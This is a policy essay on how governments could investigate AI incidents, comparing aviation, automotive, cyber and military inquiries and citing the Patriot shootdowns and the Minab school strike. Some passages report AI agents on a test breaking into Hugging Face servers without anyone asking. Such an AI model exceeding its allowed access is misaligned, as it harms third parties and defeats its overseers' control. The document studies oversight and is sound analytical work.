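Even if a public body hires and trains well, the people who know a particular AI system best will work for the company that built it. OpenAI's engineers knew how they had trained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, where the logs were and what the strange names in them meant. Their employer also had the most to lose from the findings. Investigators will misread some of the evidence if they keep such people out, but may end up with the company's version of events if they depend on them. Air accident investigators have the same problem with aircraft makers, and deal with it by including the companies in the investigation and controlling what they do.

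### The party system

In *The Party System*, the NTSB explains that it has about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, so it makes other organisations *parties* to its investigations. The FAA, which regulates US aviation, joins every air investigation by law. An airline or an engine maker takes part only if the NTSB invites it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) and the form that participants sign, *Certification of Party Representative*, set out the procedure:

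1. The investigator-in-charge chooses the parties. An organisation qualifies only if its staff, activities or products had a part in the accident and it can supply people with useful technical knowledge.
2. Each party nominates its specialists. The rules bar lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents claimants, and they keep out people with a direct role in the accident as far as practicable. A party can almost never send outside consultants.
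3. Each representative signs a promise to follow the NTSB's directions, to withhold nothing relevant and not to use the investigation to prepare for a lawsuit.
4. The representatives join working groups, each under an NTSB specialist. The group writes up its field notes together, and every member signs them, noting any objection beside the disputed passage.
5. The NTSB specialist turns the notes into a factual report. Group members can comment on the draft but cannot block it.
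6. NTSB staff write the analysis alone. The parties may submit their own proposed findings for the public file, and the five board members then decide the probable cause at a public meeting where no party may speak.

A party may not comment publicly during the investigation, and it must give the NTSB the results of any review of its own conduct. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after the company released information about the crash and blamed the driver. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of an airliner, because the company had discussed the case with reporters. Losing access probably worries companies more than the fines do, since the maximum penalty for breaking the investigation rules was $1,850 in 2022.

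In the case of the 600 infusion pumps, the natural parties would be the model's developer, the software firm that built the agent and the company that runs the purchasing portal. The developer's engineers could explain the model's settings, and the software firm's engineers could interpret its filter logs. Each would also have a motive to point out weaknesses in the other's account.

### Boeing's missing study

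The system's best-known failure came after TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996. Investigators suspected that vapour had ignited in the centre fuel tank. Boeing, a party to the investigation, told the NTSB that it had no studies that would prove or disprove the theory, but it had withheld a study of flammable vapour in the same tank on military 747s.

NTSB chairman Jim Hall commissioned an outside review from the research institute RAND. According to Salon (1999), defenders of the party system argued that everyone in the room had a conflict of interest and that these conflicts balanced out. Critics replied that the NTSB did too little to make companies disclose information that could incriminate them.

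RAND's report *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) concluded that the arrangement worked well in most circumstances, but that the parties' conflicts of interest could compromise an investigation, or appear to. It also listed weaknesses in the NTSB itself, including a lack of training, equipment and facilities and poor control of information. These weaknesses make the conflicts of interest more dangerous, because investigators who don't understand an engineer's explanation can't tell when it leaves something out.

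The concern remained six years later, when Elias (2006) reported in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board*, a briefing for the US Congress, that some experts wanted the NTSB to rely more on government laboratories and universities. That would help with general questions, such as how metal cracks or whether a difference between two sets of reruns could be due to chance, but less with questions that require knowledge held only inside the company. No agency can employ a specialist in every aircraft, and employing one for every AI model would be even harder because developers replace models within months.

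The defenders are partly right about balance, but it depends on who the parties are. In the pump case, the developer and the software firm would each prefer the other to be at fault. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI was both developer and operator. Hugging Face had good reason to contradict OpenAI but knew only what had happened on its own servers. When one company holds nearly all the knowledge, the public body has to question that company's account itself.

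### Borrowing NASA to investigate Toyota

A public body without its own experts can also borrow them from another agency, as the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, did in 2010. In August 2009, a Lexus made by Toyota had accelerated out of control near San Diego and killed four people. Toyota blamed floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal, and later pedals that stuck. It recalled millions of cars. Many drivers instead suspected the *electronic throttle*, in which sensors and a computer replace the cable between pedal and engine.

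NHTSA had looked into complaints about Toyotas several times without finding an electronic fault, but critics doubted it could find one. At a hearing in February 2010, the congressman Henry Waxman said NHTSA officials had told his staff that the agency employed no electrical or software engineers. The Department of Transportation insisted that the agency had some. A month later the department turned to NASA, whose engineers knew about computer control and electromagnetic interference, and asked the National Academies for a wider review. It expected the two studies to cost about $3 million.

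Over ten months, NASA's team analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code, tested cars whose owners had complained and bombarded some of them with electromagnetic radiation. In February 2011 it reported that it had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle wide enough to cause the dangerous high-speed incidents. Two particular faults in the pedal's sensors could together open the throttle without the computer detecting it, but the team found no sign in the warranty records that this was happening on the road. NASA also warned that the lack of proof did not rule out the electronics as a cause. The transport secretary, Ray LaHood, left out this caution and announced that there was no electronic cause.

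The argument resumed in an Oklahoma court in 2013, over the crash of a 2005 Camry that had killed one woman and injured another. Michael Barr, a software engineer who testified against Toyota, had led a team that studied the code for much longer than NASA's team had. He told the jury that a memory error could stop the part of the program that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safety checks might not catch it. He also testified that Toyota had incorrectly told NASA that the computer's memory could correct its own errors, and that NASA had believed it. The jury awarded $3 million. Toyota, which disputed Barr's conclusions, settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

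Barr's and NASA's findings were more compatible than they seemed. Barr had described a way for the software to fail, but he could not show directly that it had happened in that crash, because restarting the computer would erase any trace. Crash recorders from other Toyotas suggested that many drivers had pressed the wrong pedal. Still, if Barr was right about the memory, the borrowed experts had accepted an important fact from the company under investigation without checking it.

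The National Academies' report, *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* (2012), found that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation. But the committee was troubled that the agency could not give a convincing answer about electronics without NASA's help. The committee considered it unrealistic for NHTSA to employ experts in every relevant field, and recommended a standing panel of outside advisers instead. Later that year, Congress told the agency to set up a council on vehicle electronics and software. Progress was uneven, and in 2015 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the staff who interpreted NHTSA's statistical tests had no background in statistics.

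NHTSA got a respectable answer in less than a year by borrowing engineers from NASA. Hiring its own would have taken longer. NASA could help because it had thousands of engineers and no stake in the car industry. An agency looking for AI specialists would find no public body of that size to borrow from.

### Powers that make expertise usable

METR's team had the technical skills for its investigation at OpenAI but had to negotiate for everything else. US air accident investigators have legal powers that would have changed this:

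| Power | US air accident rules | Likely effect at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | The aircraft's operator must keep recorders and records until the NTSB takes or releases them | OpenAI would have had to keep its main model in a state that investigators could use |
| Subpoena | The NTSB can demand documents, devices and witnesses, and a federal court can enforce the demand | Investigators could have asked what OpenAI's staff knew and when |
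| Control of testing | The NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence | Investigators could have chosen the reruns, if the power covered a company's model |
| Protected testimony | The law bars the NTSB's finding of probable cause from lawsuits | Staff would have had less reason to hold back |
| Publication | The NTSB can publish a trade secret that supports a key finding, after ten days' notice | OpenAI could have objected to quotations but not removed them |

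The power to require that evidence be preserved is the least burdensome of these powers, and it should probably come first. In aviation, the operator must preserve evidence as soon as an accident happens, without waiting for an order. An equivalent duty for AI would cover the model, its settings, the surrounding software and the transcripts. It would also have to cover third parties. In the pump case, the supplier's catalogue page and the portal's logs matter as much as anything the developer holds, and neither company would know that it had evidence until somebody told it.

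Aviation offers no good precedent for giving investigators access to an AI model. An NTSB investigator can take possession of an engine, but a copy of an unreleased model would attract thieves if a small public body held it, so investigators would normally run their tests on the developer's computers. A subpoena for records might not oblige the company to restore a model it had deactivated, provide the computing power or switch off the filters that make it refuse requests, so the law would have to list these duties.

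The EU's AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model through the developer's interface or its source code, and to appoint independent experts to do so. Since August 2026 the office has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse access.

Protecting testimony gives investigators more candid evidence, but claimants lose one piece of evidence. *Federal Accident Investigations* (Rosa, 2018) explains that US law keeps the NTSB's finding of probable cause out of litigation. The underlying facts can still be used in court, and parties to an investigation have to acknowledge this when they sign up. A witness may bring a lawyer to an interview, but the lawyer may not argue for the witness's employer. Rosa also notes that the NTSB's backlog can delay lawsuits while everyone waits for data or wreckage.

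The bargain is harder to defend if someone has committed a crime, and the NTSB can lose its priority over other federal investigators when a crime is suspected. AI agents make it unclear whether anyone has committed one. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that the main US computer-misuse law requires intent to gain unauthorised access, and that in many of the 2026 cases no person had asked the agent to break in. Without a suspected crime, the police may have no grounds to demand the records. A no-fault investigator with a subpoena might then be the only public official who could obtain them.

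All these powers are weaker against foreign companies. An Australian subpoena, for example, is hard to enforce against a company in San Francisco. Aviation solved this problem by treaty. The country where an accident happens leads the investigation, and the country that designed or built the aircraft sends a representative, who can bring technical advisers from the manufacturer. Under similar rules for AI, Australia would have led the inquiry into the Medicare portal, and a US agency would have brought OpenAI's engineers and records. No such treaty exists for AI, and Australia had to rely on what OpenAI chose to disclose in an email and hand over afterwards.

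### One specialist board

A single national board would make the best use of scarce specialists. Suppose a country has four major AI cases a year, each needing five people for three months, and the cases are split evenly among eight agencies. Each agency would get one case every two years. If each kept five investigators, the eight agencies would employ 40 people, and each team would be without a major case 88% of the time. A single board with ten investigators could handle two cases at once and would rarely have more than two.

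The United States has tried something similar for hacking. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security, brought together officials and people from private companies. Its strongest work was on Chinese hackers' theft of US officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud in 2023. Egan and Nie (2026), in *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening*, credit the board with exposing a series of avoidable mistakes by Microsoft. The company took responsibility and said it was working on all 16 of the board's recommendations. The board also got Microsoft to correct its public explanation of how the hackers had obtained a crucial digital key, though neither the company nor the board ever established how they did.

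The Cyber Safety Review Board had part-time members, little money and no subpoena power. It also had trouble choosing its cases. The presidential order that created it required it to start with the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies got into several federal agencies, but it never reviewed that case. DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have given the board a basis in law, but Congress did not pass it. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone networks. Four Democratic senators asked DHS to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*, but it has not returned.

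Egan and Nie want a successor for AI with full-time experts, its own budget and the power of subpoena. Arnold and Llerena have also called for an NTSB-style body. Congress had two such proposals before it in early December 2026:

| | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations | National Cyber and AI Investigations Board |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat | Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat |
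| Introduced | September 2026 | 18 November 2026 |
| Place in government | Independent, coordinating with the commerce secretary | Inside CISA, the cybersecurity agency |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five years, at most three from one party | The bill sets rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Opening a case | Covers major incidents and near misses | Needs a majority vote under published criteria |
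| Evidence | Subpoena | Rules on access to information |
| Staff | Engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts | A separate bill would test a scheme to recruit AI specialists to CISA |

The details of Markey's bill come from *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). ExecutiveGov adds that the bill would set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describe the bipartisan bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act.

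Markey's board closely copies the NTSB, including its terms of office and its limit on members from one party. It is better suited to investigating a developer because it has an explicit power to compel evidence and does not sit inside another agency. The ROOT CAUSE Act's published criteria for choosing cases would help prevent another SolarWinds omission, and Markey's bill would benefit from similar criteria. Neither board could fine anyone or assign liability, but that need not make them powerless. The NTSB can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations, yet Elias calculates that about 83% of the more than 12,000 it had issued since 1967 led to acceptable safety improvements.

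A more serious gap in both bills is that they concern cyber incidents. An agent that orders too many pumps after misreading a number has not hacked anything, and nearly all of the older incidents that In-Q-Tel cited involved no attacker. A board that investigates only hacks would also hire people for that work. The staff described in Markey's bill are better suited to establishing which system acted and who was running it than to explaining why it acted.

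Neither bill is close to becoming law. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapse and would have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 or more seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The Senate majority is short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and both majorities are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. A law would protect a board better than an executive order did, but not completely. In 2025 President Trump removed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before Brown's term ended.

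An investigating body might be worth having even if its first version is imperfect. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the US had its first air accident investigators in the 1920s, but that the present system emerged only in the 1970s, after long arguments over independence and size.

### Sector agencies

The alternative is to let each existing agency investigate AI in its own field, and some lawmakers would prefer to start there. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, the Republican Eric Burlison wanted to know where existing laws fell short before adding new ones, and warned that a rule Congress takes two or three years to write could be out of date by the time it is finished. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, urged agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to use the authority they already have. He argued that the 2026 break-ins trace back to the people who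 designed the test environments, issued the credentials and supervised the runs.

The Tempe crash supports this view. Investigators there mostly had to explain the braking rules, the inattentive operator and Uber's management, all of which transport specialists understood. Similarly, a medical regulator would know better than an AI board what happens on a ward that runs short of pumps. Britain has taken this route for self-driving vehicles. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for dedicated inspectors, who will investigate incidents to improve safety, not to assign blame.

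But an agency that regulates an industry may have to investigate its own decisions. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Planes, Trains & Automobiles* makes this point by comparing the NTSB with the US nuclear regulator, which investigates incidents at plants it also oversees. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 for the same reason. A regulator's staff can also fall behind changes in the industry's technology, as NHTSA's difficulty with Toyota shows. And some incidents, such as the flood of malicious packages at RubyGems, belong to no sector, so it is hard to say which agency should investigate them.

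### AI institutes and hired non-profits

AI institutes already employ people who watch agents misbehave every week. CAISI would be the obvious American choice of investigating body, but Egan and Nie point out that it cannot subpoena evidence and does not specialise in investigating incidents. A bipartisan draft bill in June 2026 would have established it in law and authorised $100 million a year, ten times its present budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

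The institutes' funding problems would be easier to fix than their relationship with developers. UK AISI gets early access to unreleased models because companies agree to give it. If the same staff could later subpoena those companies, they might share less before release. A government could separate the testers from the investigators, but it would lose some of the shared expertise that made the institute attractive as an investigating body. The concern about access is much weaker where the law makes testing compulsory.

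A public body could also hire a non-profit such as METR for each case. That would fix the worst weakness of METR's position at OpenAI, because the public body would supply the legal powers and METR would no longer need an invitation. It would not be especially expensive, since the four major cases a year take five person-years of work, which would cost about $3 million even at $600,000 per person-year.

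The difficulty is a shortage of outside investigators. METR can't fill its own vacancies, and it needs good relations with developers for the rest of its work. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. His argument concerns testing before release, but it applies equally to investigating an incident in a power grid or an intelligence agency.

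A sensible arrangement would use all four. A small permanent board would hold the legal powers and employ enough specialists to judge other people's work. Sector agencies would lead investigations of accidents in their own fields and borrow the board's staff, while institutes and non-profits would provide extra people for large cases. A government can't leave out the board, because somebody has to be able to compel the evidence and recognise when it is incomplete.

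### Where incident reports go

An investigating body also needs to hear about incidents, and so far the laws send reports to a scattered group of offices:

| Rule | Who receives reports | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, less for the worst cases | The EU has agreed to delay most high-risk duties until at least December 2027 |
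| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | Without undue delay | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | US Department of Commerce | 7 days | Proposed |
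| AI Kill Switch Act | US Department of Homeland Security | 15 days | In a House committee |

Only the AI Office both receives reports about the most capable models and has the power to examine those models. In California, the Office of Emergency Services, which mostly plans for fires, floods and earthquakes, collects the reports under SB 53. The state's attorney general handles enforcement, so nobody in the state has the specific job of finding out why a model did what a report describes.

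The federal bills might not improve matters. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a broad duty to report, which covers models that try to evade human oversight. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face break-in, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured tests. Both limits could apply to the Hugging Face attack, because the agents were taking a test and most of them were copies of a model that OpenAI had never released.

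The original version of a third bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding their own incident-reporting requirements. On 19 November, one of its sponsors summarized a version that would keep state rules that are stricter than the federal ones, but she has not yet published the text. Until Congress settles this, California and New York can't be sure how long their reporting systems will last.

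### Australia's plan

Australia is designing its system in response to the Medicare portal case. The government ordered a rapid review in September 2026 and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes several of them. One is that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents with a fixed deadline. Others include legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses, and options for a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

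On reporting and criminal law, accepting these recommendations commits the government only to considering or exploring options. The government has made a firmer promise to create an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and it plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the existing AI Safety Institute would assess models independently. The government originally gave that institute A$30 million and an advisory role without statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, so the institute would probably need new powers of its own to insist on access.

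The review is a poor model for future investigations. Services Australia, which had overlooked OpenAI's email, and the Australian Signals Directorate, which helps defend government networks, both helped conduct it. By contrast, the NTSB lets the aviation regulator help gather facts but keeps it out of the analysis. The Australian government has also withheld the full report, apparently for national security reasons. The defence minister, Richard Marles, said the review found the country's cybersecurity protections to be very good, but nobody outside government can check the evidence for this.

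The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wants the government to set requirements for the people who investigate serious AI incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, asked where those people were in the plan and how anyone would know they could do the job. The 2027 legislation could address competence by requiring investigators to pass practical tests before they lead a case. Finding investigators will take longer, because a regulator that opens in 2027 will recruit from the same small group of specialists as METR, UK AISI and the AI companies.

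## Military investigations of AI-enabled weapons and decisions

Armed forces mostly investigate their own weapons and decisions, and are rarely subject to civilian investigations or reporting laws. The EU's AI Act, for example, excludes military systems. Military investigators must answer the same questions as civilian ones, but in worse conditions.

The scene of an incident may be in enemy territory, and a missile destroys itself along with much of the physical evidence. The system's logs are usually secret, so investigators need clearances to read them and outside experts can't check the findings. A contractor may own the software and employ the only people who can explain it. The enemy has reason to jam radars, set out decoys or plant false data, and investigators have to rule out such interference before they blame the system or its crew. The officers who appoint the investigators and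 decide what to publish often command the people under investigation.

### Two kinds of inquiry

US forces use two main kinds of investigation, which treat witnesses differently. The only purpose of a *safety investigation* is to prevent similar accidents. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use what a witness said under that promise to discipline anyone. Engineers from the company that built the equipment can get the same promise. In 1984 the Supreme Court ruled that the Air Force could withhold confidential statements from a crash inquiry that the makers of an ejection seat had requested.

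A *command* or *legal investigation* collects facts that commanders can use to discipline someone, settle a claim or explain the event to the public. In the Army, a commander usually appoints an officer to run it. Witnesses often give sworn statements, which prosecutors may use later, and investigators must warn a suspect of the right to remain silent. After a serious aircraft accident, the Air Force commonly runs both a safety investigation and a legal one. The safety board gives the legal board factual evidence, such as flight data, but withholds confidential testimony.

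A safety investigation is more likely than a legal one to find out why an automated system acted as it did. A programmer who can speak in confidence may admit that the software tends to confuse two kinds of target. But the victims' families may never see that finding, and commanders can't use the programmer's statement to punish anyone. A legal investigation is better at establishing who was operating the system and who is accountable, but it may lack technical expertise, because the investigating officer may be an infantry colonel who has never read a software log.

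The type of event limits which kind of investigation can be used. Pentagon rules require a legal investigation after friendly fire and make a safety investigation optional. A strike that hits its intended target does not normally count as a mishap, even if the target turns out to be a school, so the usual response is a command investigation. In that kind of investigation, an analyst who dismissed a warning has good reason to keep quiet about it.

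An inquiry's purpose can limit its results, as a recent Army investigation shows. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six US soldiers at a port in Kuwait. A US official said the investigators had looked for facts, and that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach, according to Associated Press' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. The inquiry therefore recommended no discipline. The news agency later obtained the report, which runs to nearly 400 pages, more than 50 of them blanked out by the Army. Its conclusion conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements, and it gives little advice on preventing another such attack, according to Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). One of the wounded, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, has asked Congress for an outside investigation.

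### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented cases of an automated weapon going wrong are more than 20 years old. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army units operating the Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft within a fortnight.

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where it can more easily misidentify a target. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, recalls that crews were at first told not to use the automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot units used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles,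 which flew too fast for people to manage each step.

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight towards them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query and got no reply. The crew fired and killed both airmen. The UK Ministry of Defence found that the crew had complied with the rules of engagement for self-defence.

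It was clear which system had fired and who was operating it. The hard question was why the system took an aircraft for a missile. Caplin (2004), a statement to Parliament by a British defence minister, summarises the answer of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, which found several contributory factors and no single cause:

- The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad. The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional education, explains that they covered missiles from all over the world.
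- The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, though it appeared to its crew to be working, according to FlightGlobal (2004).
- The battery was operating alone, without its full communications equipment, so it lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. Reports call this "autonomous" operation, which here describes the unit and not the machine.
- The operators were newly trained, had less than a minute to decide and were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to a US report quoted by FlightGlobal.

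The Patriot software operated as configured and the crew followed their rules, so an inquiry limited to whether each had worked correctly would have found no fault. The people best placed to prevent the deaths were those who had chosen the software's criteria, written the crew's rules and sent the battery to war without its communications equipment.

Even close allies had trouble sharing the evidence. According to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*, the British board took 12 months, partly because it was waiting for a study of the IFF equipment and partly because US technical data arrived in a format British systems could not easily use. Allies who use each other's automated weapons could agree on log formats and test them before an incident occurs.

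The second shooting took place on 2 April. After the Tornado's loss, commanders had put the launchers on standby so that a person could check again before anything fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. When radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, the tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but in automatic mode a ready launcher could fire on its own, and the first one available did. It destroyed a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

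An investigator with only the order and the launch record might conclude that the director decided to fire. That finding changes once the investigator also learns which mode the batteries were in and whether the director knew. According to Hawley, the director either did not know the mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand because the director could have aborted the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias and that the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do.

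Hawley argues more broadly that the Army treated supervising an automated weapon as an easier version of operating one, when it is a different job in which people watch a machine for hours and then have seconds to spot its mistake. A general described it to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode. In his view, the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare its crews to question it.

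This is persuasive, although Hawley had an earlier warning to vindicate. Expertise alone would not have been enough, because the Tornado's crew could not tell that their IFF had failed, and an expert at the Patriot console would still have seen an aircraft that sent no IFF reply, with little time and no wider picture. But an expert might have known how often the system raised false alarms. In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties in the war. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 missile engagements hit friendly aircraft, which leaves nine real missiles. If the system mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine true ones. Nearly a third of its alarms would then be friendly aircraft, which a crew trained mainly to react quickly would not expect.

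### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Iranian state media gave a higher figure, and in July the Associated Press (2026) reported that there was still no complete list of the dead.

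President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike, but weapons analysts identified the missile fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports, citing three sources, that within a week the US military's own early assessments indicated that it was responsible. Trump later suggested, without offering evidence, that pictures of the fragments could be "AI generated". Investigators of future strikes will probably have to authenticate such pictures before anyone accepts them.

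It is less clear which software helped to choose the school. US forces planned the strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images and other intelligence, identifies priority targets and helps choose weapons, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site. But heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* cites analyses suggesting that a chatbot like Claude had no decisive role in the selection. Both reports could be right, since a target in Maven might come from an old list, an ordinary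 ranking program or a language model.

Nearly everything public about why the strike happened comes from anonymous officials. They allege three main failures.

The first is old intelligence. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. The Decoder adds that this database dates from the 1980s and that its replacement is years late.

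Officials also told CNN that senior commanders bypassed the Pentagon target-development platform's alerts to recheck old intelligence, and did so for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The third allegation is excessive reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, citing Bloomberg, reports that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven had cut hours of work to minutes, and that nobody from the teams that work to prevent civilian harm reviewed the site.

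The last two allegations are hard to reconcile. One is that commanders overrode the software's alerts, and the other is that staff waited for Maven to flag a problem and it never did, which would mean they misunderstood what it could do. Both could be true if the alerts came from a different program than the one staff relied on, or if only some people saw them. Overridden alerts would require rules on who may dismiss them, while misplaced trust would require better software and training. A log of every alert and who dismissed it would probably show quickly what happened.

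In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials blame people and out-of-date information. The old record would also have misled a planner using a paper map. AI could still have contributed if the faster process removed the time in which someone would have looked at a recent picture. Checking 1,000 targets for two hours each would take 50 analysts one 40-hour week. The United States chose when to start the war, so its commanders could probably have found that time, although officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first assault had reduced the time available.

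Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had been to blame, the Hindustan Times reports. This may accurately describe its contract. To test this, investigators would also need the user manuals and training slides to see what Palantir had told staff to expect. The company has since added tools to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. These tools show that such a check was possible, but not that the earlier version malfunctioned.

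Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. A developer may be unable to see what its model does on a customer's secret network, so the Pentagon and Palantir presumably hold the best evidence.

By 26 November the Pentagon had released no findings. It had appointed a general from outside Central Command to investigate, and planned to interview everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Lawmakers say the general submitted a report in April. In May the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom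 Chief Says* (2026). In October Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) from Crust News, a strongly partisan site.

Analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence as a standard step after a notable strike. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this review by early July and that Central Command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers. One US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the review, and that the delay came from failures going back years. Cohen's sources said the review and the investigation could have run at the same time. They also recalled that the agency's 2025 review of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump's account of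 their success, and that the agency's director later lost his job. That gives analysts a reason to be cautious about what they write.

### Records that would locate the fault

A strike can go wrong because of the data, the software, what the screen showed or what a person decided. Investigators need different records and different skills to test each possibility, and they have to consider the enemy as well:

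| Possible fault | Records | Who can interpret them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Every version of the target's database entry, dates of images, analysts' notes in other systems | Imagery analyst, database engineer |
| Software output | Software and model versions, inputs, ranked lists of targets | Machine-learning engineer with a clearance |
| Screen | What each user saw, which alerts appeared and how users dismissed them | Human-factors specialist |
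| Human decision | Orders, approvals, chat and voice logs, time spent on the target | Targeting officer, military lawyer, trained interviewer |
| Enemy interference | Radar, network and signals records | Electronic-warfare and cyber specialists |

With these records, investigators could replay the Minab case with one thing changed. If correcting the database entry removed the school from the target list, the old entry would be a causal factor. To test the effect of speed, they could plant 20 outdated entries in a practice target list. Suppose crews working at wartime pace catch 12 of them and crews with more time catch 19. If each catch is independent and pace has no effect, a difference that large would occur about 2% of the time.

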